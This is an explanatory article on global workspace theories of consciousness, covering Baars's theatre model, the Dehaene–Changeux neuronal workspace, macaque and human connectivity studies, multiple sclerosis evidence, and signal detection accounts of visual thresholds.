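# Global workspace theories of consciousness: how signals gain access, spread through the cortex and are routed

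## Global workspace theories and the terms they use

Global workspace theories are theories in psychology and neuroscience about what separates conscious from unconscious mental processes. According to these theories, the brain contains many specialized systems that work side by side without consciousness, and information becomes conscious when a shared system of limited capacity, the global workspace, makes it available to all of them at once. The psychologist Bernard Baars published the first such theory in 1988. Since 1998, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues in Paris have developed a version that ties the workspace to particular neurons and connections in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain.

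In many of the experiments behind these theories, a faint image appears on a screen for a few hundredths of a second and a volunteer reports whether it was visible. *Spontaneous slow cortical potentials and brain oscillations independently influence conscious visual perception* (*PLOS Biology*, 2025) describes an experiment in which the image was a low-contrast patch of tilted stripes, shown for 33 to 66 milliseconds. Subjects reported seeing the patch on 48.9% of the trials that included it, and almost never on blank trials. The same faint patch could therefore reach awareness on one trial and fail to on the next. Subjects also had to name the tilt every time, guessing if necessary. They were right on 96.8% of trials when they saw the patch and 62.0% when they missed it, where guessing alone would give 50%.

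Subjects would score about 62% if the tilt determined their answer on roughly a quarter of the missed trials and they guessed on the rest. Some of the excess over chance may come from trials on which a cautious subject glimpsed the stimulus faintly but reported not seeing it. But the result fits a large body of evidence that a stimulus can influence the behaviour of someone who denies seeing it.

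Baars called the comparison of similar conscious and unconscious processes contrastive analysis. It is the field's main tool because scientists can study something only by comparing its presence with its absence. Early experiments often made the comparison by changing the stimulus, for instance by showing a word for a longer or shorter time. The 2014 paper *Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research* explains that this can confound the comparison, because unconscious processing may also respond to the physical difference between the stimuli. With a patch at the edge of visibility, experimenters can keep the picture constant and sort the trials afterwards by what the subject reported.

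This relies heavily on the reports. Dehaene and Changeux (2011), in *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing*, defend them as the primary data of the field and note that subjective reports and objective performance usually agree. In one masking experiment, the two gave almost identical thresholds across subjects (r² = 0.96). A harder problem is that seen and missed trials also differ in what comes before seeing, such as a chance moment of greater attention, and in what comes after it, such as preparing the answer. A brain signal that separates the two sets of trials could therefore reflect seeing itself or the stages before or after it.

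### Baars's theatre

Baars began by asking why a brain with so much parallel machinery has such a small conscious capacity, a puzzle he summarizes in *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997). People can hold about seven unrelated items in immediate memory, or about four if they cannot rehearse them, and when two stories play at once, one in each ear, they can follow only one. The unconscious brain has a much greater capacity. An educated English speaker knows about 100,000 words and finds the meaning of each in a fraction of a second, with no awareness of the search.

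Baars proposed that consciousness, which holds little at a time, gives access to the brain's vast unconscious resources. His model came from artificial intelligence, where groups under Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had built systems in which many specialist programs cooperated on a problem through a common memory. Baars compared the mind to a theatre. The stage is working memory, where people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Attention is a spotlight, and whatever it lights on the stage is the content of consciousness at that moment. The audience in the dark is made up of processors, which are specialized brain systems that can work without consciousness. Sending the lit content to all of them is called the broadcast. Behind the scenes, other unconscious systems shape what appears in the spotlight.

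In one demonstration of what a broadcast does, Baars used the ambiguous word "set". A person who reads "tennis: set" and then "tools: set" understands "set" differently each time, and its other meanings do not come to mind. Becoming conscious of "tools" is enough to make it available to the unconscious systems that interpret the next word. Baars argued that nobody had shown people combining two separate pieces of information this way when the input was unconscious. Later work suggests that this limit exists but is less strict. Dehaene and Changeux cite a finding that a number shown too briefly to be seen can enter one arithmetical operation, but not a chain of two.

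The 1988 theory was psychological, and its claims about the brain were loose. Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021), in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, stress that it made no claim about the role of the cortex. Baars did suggest a system of connections between the brainstem and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, as the main seat of the workspace. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, object that this confuses the level of consciousness with its content. The level is a person's overall state, such as being awake, drowsy or comatose, and the brainstem does much to control it. The content is what the person is experiencing, such as a red rose rather than a yellow sun. Someone can be fully awake and still miss the striped patch, so a theory of the difference between seeing and missing it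 needs a mechanism for content.

### The neuronal version

The global neuronal workspace (GNW) is the Paris group's proposal. In *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) divide the brain into two computational spaces. One consists of processors, whose connections are mostly local or medium-range, so each shares little of its information with the others. The other consists of neurons with long axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, which link distant cortical areas in both directions. These neurons are found in many areas but are especially dense in parts of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and of the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the head. Because they all interconnect, and the active ones inhibit the rest, the workspace can hold only one representation at a time, while the processors can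 hold many.

The 1998 paper was about mental effort and simulated the Stroop task, in which a person must name the ink colour of a conflicting colour word (say "green" for the word "blue" in green ink). The model network named plain colours, or read words, with its processors alone. When it had to name the ink colour despite the word, it first made a run of errors. Different patterns of workspace activity then came and went for about 30 trials before the network settled on one that worked. In that pattern, signals descending from the workspace strengthened the colour processor and weakened the word processor. Each descending signal multiplies a processor's input by a factor between 0 and 2, where 1 leaves the input unchanged. The simulation shows that such an architecture can perform the task without a supervisor inside it. However, the network is very small, and the simulation is not evidence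 that the brain works this way.

Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, turned this account of effort into a theory of consciousness. They start from how much the brain can do unconsciously. In one experiment, subjects pressed a button to say whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before it appeared, the experimenters flashed another number, hidden by masks. The hidden number activated the motor cortex for the hand that would have given the correct answer to it. The subjects' brains had therefore applied an arbitrary instruction, given minutes earlier, to a number they never saw.

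Dehaene and Naccache then list, more tentatively, three abilities that do seem to require consciousness:

- keeping information active for more than a few hundred milliseconds after the stimulus has gone
- combining mental operations in a new way
- starting an action spontaneously

The evidence for the last comes partly from blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Some can point accurately at objects there when an experimenter makes them guess, but they never reach for such an object on their own initiative.

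On this account, a processor's content can enter the workspace only if neurons represent it by their current firing and those neurons have connections to and from the workspace. Hearing illustrates the first condition. People can attend to where a sound comes from, but they are not aware of the tiny difference in arrival time between the two ears that the brain uses to locate the sound, because that difference is encoded in wiring rather than in firing. The systems that regulate blood pressure may fail the second condition, which would explain why people cannot become aware of them through introspection.

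### Is broadcast the same thing as experience?

So far this is a theory about which information the brain can use, and for what. In 2001, Dehaene and Naccache added a much bolder postulate, that the global availability of information is "what we subjectively experience as a conscious state". On this view, availability and the experience are the same thing, so availability neither causes the experience nor accompanies it. Baars wrote in 1997 that consciousness "creates" global access, which reads more like a cause and its effect. Dehaene still quotes the 2001 sentence as a central statement of the theory in his 2025–26 lecture course, *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*.

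The philosopher Ned Block distinguished conscious access from phenomenal consciousness, which makes the claim that they are identical contentious. Conscious access is the event by which a piece of information becomes reportable and usable by many mental processes. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like for the person who has it, whether or not that person can report it. If the two are not identical, the GNW may be a correct theory of access and still leave experience unexplained. Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme suspect that people have experiences that never reach the workspace, for instance of clearly visible things to which they are not attending.

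It is hard to see what experiment would settle whether consciousness is the same thing as access, because the usual evidence that someone had an experience is a report, and a report already requires access. Mashour and colleagues avoid the problem by writing "conscious access" instead of "consciousness". It makes sense to read the experiments as being about conscious access too, since nearly all of them measure access. A result that confirms the GNW's account of access does not by itself confirm that consciousness and access are the same thing.

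### Where the workspace is

Baars's own version has diverged from the Paris one. In *Global Workspace Dynamics*, Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013) argue that the workspace is a function that moves around, not a single anatomical hub, because conscious contents vary without limit. Any region of the cortex and thalamus can become the source of a broadcast when the signals competing there settle on one interpretation, and the broadcast lasts about 100 to 200 milliseconds. For example, the broadcast might start in the primary visual cortex for the sight of a single star, and in the prefrontal cortex for the feeling of having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

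Dehaene and Naccache also wrote that it would be wrong to identify the workspace with a fixed set of areas, since its membership changes from moment to moment. The GNW differs from Baars's theory mainly in making stronger predictions. For Dehaene, workspace activity, including that of prefrontal neurons, should contain a complete code for whatever a person is conscious of. Baars, Geld and Kozma think the prefrontal cortex takes part in conscious vision, but they write that their theory is neutral on whether any region is dominant. A clear case of conscious sight with no trace of its content in prefrontal neurons would therefore damage the GNW but not Baars's theory. This makes the GNW easier to test, and most of the evidence bears on it.

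### Two rivals

Lamme's theory of local recurrent processing places experience earlier and further back in the brain than workspace theories do. After a stimulus arrives, activity runs from lower visual areas to higher ones and back again, forming loops. The early loops lie within the visual cortex, and later ones include frontal and parietal areas. For Lamme, the early loops are enough for seeing, and the later ones enable a person to report it. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives broadcasting no role. It equates consciousness with a system's integrated structure of causes and effects, roughly how much the parts constrain one another as a whole beyond what they do separately. Its proponents expect to find that structure mainly towards the back of the cortex. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a survey in which only 7% of experiments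 tested more than one theory of consciousness, and only 15% challenged one.

### Connections and recordings

All three theories depend on the direction in which signals travel. Anatomists order cortical areas in a hierarchy, from early sensory areas, such as the primary visual cortex at the back of the head, to association areas, such as the prefrontal cortex, which combine many kinds of information. Feedforward connections run up this hierarchy, and feedback connections run down it. Both release the transmitter glutamate, which acts on several kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors respond within a few milliseconds and quickly stop. NMDA receptors act for many tens of milliseconds, but they pass little current unless the receiving neuron is already partly excited.

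*The Global Neuronal Workspace Model of Conscious Access* (Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache, 2011) describes the Paris group's simulations, in which feedforward signals act through AMPA receptors and feedback signals mainly through NMDA receptors. This deliberate simplification lets feedforward signals carry new information up the hierarchy quickly, while feedback prolongs existing activity. The simulations also reproduce the puzzle of the striped patch, in that the same brief input dies out on one run and on another sets off ignition, a sudden, self-sustaining rise of activity, depending on the network's spontaneous activity when the input arrives.

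Researchers have five main methods of looking for such events in a living brain, and each has a drawback. The spatial figures below are approximate.

| Method | What it measures | Time | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI (fMRI) | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity | Seconds | A few millimetres, across the whole brain |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltages at the scalp | Milliseconds | Centimetres |
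| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Magnetic fields outside the head | Milliseconds | Often somewhat finer than EEG |
| Intracranial recording | Voltages at electrodes on or in the brain | Milliseconds | Millimetres, but only near the electrodes |
| Single-neuron recording | The firing of individual cells | A millisecond or less | One cell |

An fMRI scan can thus show that a prefrontal area was more active on seen trials, but not whether the activity came before the person saw the patch or while they were choosing a button. EEG can tell these apart but locates the signal only roughly. Recordings inside the skull can show both when and where activity occurs, but in people they depend on patients, mostly with epilepsy, in whom surgeons have placed electrodes for medical reasons. A 2026 review of that work, *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, counts only two studies of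 how single human neurons outside the medial (inner) temporal lobe respond to consciously seen stimuli. Most single-cell evidence about the prefrontal cortex therefore comes from monkeys.

The GNW has to explain why the signal from the striped patch enters the workspace on one trial but not the next, how that signal travels from the back of the cortex to the areas where workspace neurons are dense, and what determines which processors then receive it.

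## The sparse long-distance wiring of the cortex

A signal from the striped patch enters the cortex at the back of the head and, according to the GNW, has to reach workspace neurons that are densest further forward. The fibres that could carry it run through the white matter, the tissue beneath the cortex, which consists mostly of axons. In *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, Dehaene calls the long-distance connections a sparse set but reports that 66% of cortical area pairs are connected. Since that is two thirds of the pairs, "sparse" describes the number of axons in a long link, and the number of areas a single neuron reaches, much better than it describes the number of links.

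### Counting links in the macaque

The 66% figure comes from monkeys. Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues (2013), in *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures*, divided the macaque cortex into 91 areas and injected a retrograde tracer into 29 of them. Axon endings at the injection site take up the tracer, and the axons carry it back to their cell bodies. Counting the labelled cells in slices of the brain then shows which areas send axons to the injected one, and roughly how many. The dataset covers 28 animals and 1,615 pathways, according to *Connection strength of the macaque connectome augments topological and functional network attributes*.

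An injection reveals what an area receives but not what it sends, so the team knows the wiring in both directions only among the 29 injected areas. Of the 29 × 28 = 812 possible one-way links between these areas, 536 exist, which gives the 66%. Earlier maps, which pooled published studies, gave lower densities, between 5% and 37%, partly because some of them counted every untested pair as unconnected. The new injections revealed 36% more connections than anyone had reported, and most of the additions join distant areas through few axons.

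Some pathways may contain too few labelled neurons to count as links. Excluding those that averaged fewer than 10 labelled neurons per injection lowers the density to 53%. But earlier publications had already reported 37% of these pathways, so they are unlikely to be mere noise.

Most of the missing connections are between distant areas. Of the areas within 10 mm of an injected area, 99% project to it. The share is 85% at 10 to 20 mm, between 50% and 60% at 20 to 40 mm, and under 40% beyond 40 mm.

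### How strength falls with distance

Pairs of cortical areas differ far more in how strongly they are linked than in whether they are linked. Markov and colleagues measure a link's strength as the number of labelled cells in the source area divided by all the labelled cells outside the injected area. By this measure, the strongest link is about 100,000 times as strong as the weakest. About 80% of the connections in the cortex stay within a single area, and only about 5% come from beyond the immediately neighbouring areas.

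The number of axons that run a distance d through the white matter follows an exponential distance rule:

p(d) = c × e^(−λd)

Here c is a constant that sets the scale, and λ is the rate of decline, which the team estimated at 0.188 per millimetre for the macaque. The count therefore halves about every 3.7 mm. For every 10,000 axons that travel 10 mm, the rule predicts about 1,530 that travel 20 mm, 230 for 30 mm, 36 for 40 mm and 5 for 50 mm. Over 60 mm the predicted count falls about 80,000-fold, which is nearly the whole measured range of connection strengths.

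In *A Predictive Network Model of Cerebral Cortical Connectivity* (2013), the same group tested how much of the network follows from this rule alone. They generated random networks in which long axons were as rare as the rule predicts, and others in which length made no difference. The networks that followed the rule matched the real cortex in many respects, including its groups of ten areas in which every possible link exists. The others never produced such a group of eight or more areas. Horvát, Gămănuț and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial Embedding and Wiring Cost Constrain the Functional Layout*, found the same principle in the mouse.

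Long axons matter more in a larger brain but are harder to supply. The commentary *Principles of Network Architecture Emerging from Comparisons of the Cerebral Cortex* puts the furthest reach of axons from one injection at about 10 mm in a mouse and 50 mm in a macaque. That is far enough for any spot in the mouse cortex to contact any other, but it covers only about half the distance in the macaque, so some messages have to pass through intermediate areas.

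Relays may carry signals more reliably than weak direct links. Markov and colleagues treat the strength of a link as the probability that activity in the source area sets off activity in the target, and they multiply the probabilities along a route. If a direct link has a strength of 0.0001 and a detour through one other area has two links of 0.05 each, the detour has a probability of 0.0025, 25 times that of the direct link. When the team deleted links, weakest first, the network's overall efficiency, measured this way, held steady until the density had fallen from 66% to about 24%. The deleted links averaged 27 mm in length and the remaining links 16 mm.

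On this measure the network could carry nearly all its traffic along chains of short, strong links. The measure is crude, as the team acknowledges, because it treats each step as independent and ignores whether the receiving neurons are already excited. Markov and colleagues speculate that the weak long links do something else, such as keeping distant areas in rhythm with each other. For the GNW to work, either the long links must have a role of that sort or the broadcast must travel by relay, because a direct link of a few dozen axons is unlikely to deliver a detailed message.

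### Layers, direction and the dense core

The cortex has six layers, and the layer where an axon starts indicates whether it is feedforward or feedback. Feedforward axons start mainly in the upper layers and end in layer 4 of the next area, while feedback axons start mainly in the deep layers and avoid layer 4. The share of labelled cells that lie in the upper layers therefore gives the direction of a link, and Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013) use it in *Anatomy of hierarchy* to estimate how far apart two areas are in the cortical hierarchy. V4 is a visual area in the middle of that hierarchy. On its feedforward links to frontal, parietal and temporal areas in the network's core, about 90% of the labelled cells lie in the upper layers, compared with about 4% on the feedback links from those areas.

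Retrograde tracing can also show how far a single neuron's output spreads. Researchers injected one dye into a higher area and a different one into a lower area, then looked in between for cells that had picked up both, and found almost none. An area in the middle of the hierarchy therefore sends signals both up and down, but through separate populations of neurons. This fits the view of Mashour and colleagues that a distributed population of workspace neurons can receive from and send to every processor, but it would not fit a view in which individual neurons each contact the whole brain.

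Of the 29 areas, 17 form a core in which 92% of the possible links exist. The figure is 49% among the other 12 areas and 54% between the two groups. The core includes all seven prefrontal areas that the team injected, along with premotor, parietal and temporal areas and one area in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. The visual areas V1, V2, V4 and MT and the primary motor cortex are outside it. Mashour and colleagues interpret the core as the bottleneck that the GNW requires, a set of association areas through which information can pass from any processor to any other.

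The core matches the theory, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The core includes 17 of the 29 areas, so it is not very exclusive. Links between core and periphery are also weaker on average than those within either group, and a broadcast would have to travel along these weaker links to reach the processors. The distance rule produces a dense core without any reference to consciousness. Evolution may still have put such a core to use for broadcasting, but we would expect a cortex that economizes on wiring to have one whether or not the GNW is true.

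### The cells of the workspace

The GNW assigns the main role to large pyramidal cells in layers II and III, with a contribution from those in layer V. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, each have a long axon and a branching tree of dendrites, the fibres that receive input. Dehaene points to old and new anatomical studies in which these upper-layer cells are larger in the prefrontal cortex than in sensory cortex and have much bigger dendritic trees. A cell with a bigger tree can combine more inputs. The number of spines, the small bumps on dendrites where excitatory connections form, also rises along the cortical hierarchy. *Mechanisms of distributed working memory in a large-scale network of macaque neocortex* uses this gradient to set the strength of excitation in a simulation of 30 areas.

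The layers these axons come from fit the theory less well. In Markov and colleagues' scheme, which is based on visual cortex, the large cells at the bottom of layer 3 send long axons up the hierarchy. Long downward axons come mostly from layer 6, and layer 5 supplies short upward ones. A broadcast from the prefrontal cortex to the visual areas has to travel down the hierarchy. If the scheme also holds in the prefrontal cortex, layer 2/3 cells are well placed to bring information into the workspace and pass it among higher areas, but other cells would send much of the long-distance signal to sensory processors. The descending axons end largely in layer 1, at the surface of the cortex, where the topmost dendrites of cells in layers 3 and 5 can pick up their signals.

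### The rich club in human brains

Researchers cannot inject tracers into living people to map these connections, so the human evidence comes from diffusion MRI. Water moves more easily along a bundle of axons than across it, and software uses this to reconstruct likely routes through the white matter. This indirect method can show connections that do not exist and miss ones that do, as *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* points out, and it does not show which way the signals run.

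Researchers using this technique have found a rich club, a set of highly connected regions that also connect heavily with one another (Grayson, Ray and colleagues, 2014, *Structural and Functional Rich Club Organization of the Brain*). The review *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure* describes a division of the brain into 82 regions, 12 of which formed the club. These 12 were spread across both hemispheres, in the superior frontal cortex, the superior parietal cortex, the precuneus (on the inner surface of the parietal lobe), the hippocampus, the putamen and the thalamus. About 69% of all paths in the network involved the club, which accounted for 40% of the total wiring cost. In a simulated network, weakening the links between club members reduced efficiency more than weakening other links did.

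Dehaene also calls the macaque core a rich club, but it only partly matches the human one. Both include frontal and parietal cortex, but the human club also includes the hippocampus, putamen and thalamus, which lie outside the cortical areas that the macaque team mapped. In either species, a rich club shows where signals could converge, but not what those signals are or whether any of them are conscious.

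### A search for the workspace in a thousand people

Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach (2021), in *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*, looked for the workspace in brain activity instead of anatomy. They used fMRI scans of 1,003 people at rest and during seven tasks, including gambling, language and working memory. For each pair of regions X and Y, out of 80 brain regions, they measured how much X's past activity improves a prediction of Y's future activity beyond what Y's own past gives. They normalized this improvement and treated it as the flow of information from X to Y.

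Sensory regions sent the most and association regions received the most. For each task, Deco and colleagues then picked out a "functional rich club", a set of regions that had strong links with one another, a high incoming flow and a low outgoing one. They defined the global workspace as the regions that belonged to the club in all seven tasks and at rest. Eight qualified:

- the left precuneus and left posterior cingulate cortex
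- the isthmus of the cingulate cortex, its narrow rear end, on both sides
- the left putamen and left nucleus accumbens, which are deep structures with a part in movement and reward
- the right hippocampus and right amygdala

The club does not include the lateral prefrontal cortex, the region most emphasized in the GNW. When the team relaxed the rule to include regions that belonged to the club in only four of the eight conditions, a frontal part of the cingulate cortex qualified, but the lateral prefrontal cortex still did not. Of the club's regions, only the left precuneus and the right isthmus also belonged to the anatomical rich club that the team computed from diffusion scans.

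Deco and colleagues regard their result as consistent with the GNW because the regions cover memory, value, attention and perception. This seems generous, since in the GNW the systems for memory and evaluation are processors that the workspace connects and are separate from the workspace itself. The precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex are a better match, because Mashour and colleagues name both as hubs that may matter as much as the prefrontal cortex.

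The study is not clear evidence against a prefrontal workspace either. Its definition favors regions that receive much and send little, whereas a region that broadcasts should do both extensively. It also excludes any region that drops out in a single task, although under the GNW, membership should change with the content. Participants did not have to report whether they saw something, so the study has no contrast between seen and unseen stimuli. According to the paper, the study also did not examine ignition, because fMRI is too slow to capture it easily.

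Removing all ten members of the resting-state club from a computer model of the resting brain disrupted the simulated flow more than removing other regions did. The difference was significant with five members removed but not with four. The model's flow pattern correlated with the measured one at about 0.6, so these lesions are better evidence about the model than about what would happen to a patient.

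### When the long tracts are damaged

If conscious access depends on long axons, damage to them should make it harder to see a brief image but spare unconscious processing in nearby circuits. Multiple sclerosis can test this because it strips axons of myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds their signals. Reuter, Del Cul and colleagues (2007), in *Intact subliminal processing and delayed conscious access in multiple sclerosis*, found the predicted pattern in patients with the relapsing form of the disease. Dehaene's recent lectures credit this study with a link to damaged tracts, but the direct evidence came from a measurement two years later.

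In *White matter damage impairs access to consciousness in multiple sclerosis*, Reuter, Del Cul and colleagues (2009) tested 18 people at the first clinical stage of multiple sclerosis and 18 matched controls. A digit appeared for 16 milliseconds, followed after a delay of up to 150 milliseconds by a ring of symbols around it that acted as a mask. Subjects judged whether the digit was larger than five and rated how visible it was. Visibility rises suddenly as the delay grows, and the team defined the threshold as the delay at which it rose most steeply.

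Patients needed a longer delay than controls, 69 milliseconds against 57 on the judgements and 73 against 59 on the ratings. But a masked digit that participants could not see sped up or slowed down their responses to a later visible digit by a similar amount in both groups, so the patients' early visual route seemed to work. The team also excluded anyone with a history of optic nerve inflammation.

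They then used a type of MRI sensitive to myelin loss. Patients with more damage in the white matter under the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex had higher thresholds (the correlation between tissue health and threshold was −0.77). So did patients with more damage in the right occipito-frontal fasciculus, a long tract between the back and front of the brain (−0.69). Both findings fit the GNW. A third correlation, of about the same size, was in the left cerebellum, which has no particular role in the theory. The team had also searched the white matter for places that correlated with the threshold and then retested those places in the same 18 patients, which tends to exaggerate correlations.

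A later and larger study, *Delayed access to conscious processing in multiple sclerosis*, compared 30 patients with 34 controls in an fMRI masking experiment and again found slower access in the patients. The delay was associated with weaker fibres in the corpus callosum, which joins the two hemispheres, and with a poorer connection between the right insula and the primary visual areas. But the patients' brains responded less than the controls' during unconscious processing, and no differently during conscious processing. On the simplest reading of the GNW, the weaker response should appear during conscious processing instead.

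Dehaene's *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente* reports a 2021 result by Berkovitch and colleagues on schizophrenia. Patients' thresholds correlated with abnormal fractional anisotropy, a measure of how strongly water movement favours one direction, in three long tracts that are part of the workspace according to the GNW. Schizophrenia also affects attention, motivation and brain chemistry, and most patients take drugs that act on that chemistry, so a raised threshold could have several causes.

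None of these studies intervened on a tract. A disease that damages axons in many places could raise the threshold by damaging one tract, yet the threshold would correlate with damage in all of them. The amount of visible scarring did not predict the threshold in the 2009 study, which argues against the threshold simply tracking total damage. But the scans also showed weaker trends in several other places, including a tract between the occipital and temporal lobes, where damage would fit Lamme's theory of visual loops equally well. A long tract can also hold axons running in both directions, so damage to it may make it hard to get the signal to the front of the brain or to send it back. Injuries to the prefrontal cortex itself give a more direct test of its role.

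## How stimulus strength, attention and competition decide what gets in

Intact wiring makes conscious access possible, but it cannot explain why a healthy person sees the striped patch on one trial and misses it on the next. Workspace theorists look at how much activity the stimulus sets off, whether attention amplifies that activity, and whether something else already occupies the workspace. Researchers use "salience" for several of these influences, so we first need to separate its meanings.

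### Three meanings of salience

Salience is how strongly a stimulus draws processing. It can come from the stimulus's physical energy, as with a bright flash or a loud bang, or from contrast with the surroundings, as when one red dot stands out among equally bright green ones. It can also come from relevance to the person's goals and feelings. Someone looking for their keys notices key-shaped things, and a snake catches almost anyone's eye.

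Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006), in *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, use "bottom-up" strength to mean physical strength, less whatever a mask takes away. They treat the other kinds of salience as causes of attention. A sharp onset, emotional content or great physical strength can activate the frontal eye fields, which direct eye movements, or pathways through the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe with a role in emotion. The attention that follows amplifies the stimulus and makes it easier to see. Relevance to a person's goals matters most in the theory's account of what the workspace is for. *La temporalité du traitement conscient* (Dehaene, 2026) describes the workspace as a system that evolved to select and broadcast information relevant to its current goals.

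In vision, contrast and relevance seem to act through the same mechanism. *The attentional requirements of consciousness* (Cohen, Cavanagh and colleagues, 2012) describes a "salience map", a map of the visual field in which activity at a location draws attention there. The brain areas that plan eye movements contain such a map. When experimenters pass a strong enough current into one point on it, the eyes jump to the matching place in the scene. A weaker current leaves the eyes still but strengthens the responses of visual neurons that cover that place. One proposal is that expected and surprising targets both raise activity on the map, and then act on the visual cortex through the same descending connections.

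Emotional relevance can make a stimulus easier to detect without changing its physical strength. Raphael Guex and colleagues cite studies in which people detected emotional targets more often than neutral ones in a rapid stream of images, and the amygdala responded more strongly when they did. Adam Anderson and Elizabeth Phelps reported in 2001 that damage to the amygdala impairs this advantage, so the amygdala seems to help cause it.

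### From strength to a report

Near the edge of visibility, a person's reports of the same stimulus vary from trial to trial, so no single strength separates the stimuli they never see from those they always see. Researchers therefore usually define the threshold as the strength at which a person reports the stimulus on some fixed share of trials, often half.

Signal detection theory explains the variation. On every trial the brain has some amount of evidence that a patch was there. Neural noise makes this amount vary, so a blank screen sometimes produces a lot of evidence and a real patch sometimes produces little. The observer answers "yes" when the evidence passes a criterion. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence on patch trials and on blank trials, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Bias is where the observer places the criterion.

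Experimenters can calculate both from two numbers, the hit rate H (the share of patch trials with a "yes") and the false-alarm rate F (the share of blank trials with a "yes"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means a cautious observer. Three imaginary observers might answer as follows:

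| Observer | "Yes" to a patch | "Yes" to a blank | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 | 0 |
| Cautious | 50% | 16% | 0 − (−1) = 1 | 0.5 |
| Liberal | 84% | 50% | 1 − 0 = 1 | −0.5 |

All three observers pick up the same amount of information from the screen. The liberal observer reports far more patches than the cautious one only because they are more willing to say "yes".

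This matters for the striped-patch experiment, in which subjects reported 48.9% of the patches and almost never reported one on a blank trial. If they did so on 1% of blank trials, their d′ was about 2.3, which is high, and their criterion was very cautious. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have reported about 87% of the patches, with false alarms on about 13% of the blanks. Many of the "missed" patches may therefore have produced a fair amount of evidence, but less than the subjects needed to say "yes".

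Researchers disagree about which trials to call unconscious. According to *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes*, psychophysicists have traditionally called a masked stimulus subliminal only if it passes an objective signal-detection test. The test usually requires d′ to be zero, meaning that observers do no better than chance. The missed patches were not subliminal by that rule, since subjects named the tilt correctly 62% of the time. Dehaene and his colleagues rely on subjects' reports instead, ideally on a graded scale.

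Signal detection theory also explains why detection rises along an S-shaped curve as contrast increases. An observer might say "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion of 2. If the evidence grows in proportion to contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, contrasts that add 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of evidence produce a "yes" on about 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98% of trials. The curve is steepest in the middle because a small increase in contrast there pushes the most trials over the criterion, while at either end nearly all trials already fall on one side of it.

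Masking experiments give a similar curve when the delay before the mask is lengthened, as in the multiple sclerosis experiments. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, put the threshold at a delay of about 50 milliseconds. The S shape alone is weak evidence for a switch in the brain, because the imaginary observer above produces an S-shaped curve even though its response grows in a straight line. Single-trial responses that fall into two separate groups, with few in between, would be stronger evidence.

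### Strength and attention combined

Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues proposed their 2006 taxonomy because imaging studies had produced conflicting results about which brain areas matter for conscious sight. They argued that a stimulus needs both strength and attention to become conscious, and that researchers had confused two ways of missing it. A subliminal stimulus is too weak or brief to see consciously, even when the person attends to it. A preconscious stimulus is strong enough, but the person doesn't consciously see it because their attention is elsewhere.

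| | Attention elsewhere | Attention on the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak or masked** | Subliminal, with little or no effect on behaviour. Example: a hidden number that appears at an unattended moment | Subliminal, with some effect on behaviour. Example: a target in a blindsight patient's blind field, with a cue |
| **Strong** | Preconscious. Example: an unexpected object in plain view during another task | Conscious. Example: an unmasked word that the person is reading |

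The example in the top left is from Naccache and colleagues. A masked number affected responses to a visible number just after it, but only when subjects could attend to the moment the pair appeared. The example in the top right is GY, a patient with blindsight. When GY saw an arrow pointing to a place in the blind part of the visual field, GY responded faster and more accurately to a target there, but still denied seeing the target.

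The evidence for the bottom-left case comes from studies of inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one task fail to notice something unexpected. Even an object at the centre of gaze for 700 milliseconds can go unnoticed. For the bottom-right case, the evidence is that words people attended to and could see activated parietal, prefrontal and cingulate areas that the same words did not activate when masked.

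On this account, strong but unattended stimuli cause a lot of activity in the visual cortex. Loops of medium-range connections sustain this activity for a few hundred milliseconds, and the stimulus can become conscious if the workspace frees up in that time. A weak stimulus can't become conscious after such a delay. Recordings in monkeys show that weak signals can die out on their way from the visual to the frontal cortex.

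Dehaene and colleagues used the grid to reinterpret an experiment by Tse and colleagues (2005), who compared masked and unmasked images while subjects attended to something else. Only visual areas at the back of the brain responded differently to the two, and Tse's team concluded that conscious vision takes place there. Dehaene's team argued that the experiment compared subliminal images with preconscious ones, so the subjects were conscious of neither. They objected that Tse's team had tested whether people could see the images only in a separate block of trials, where subjects attended to them, instead of asking on every trial. This is a good objection, but the reinterpretation depends on the disputed claim that people don't experience images they aren't attending to. If they do, Tse's team made the right comparison.

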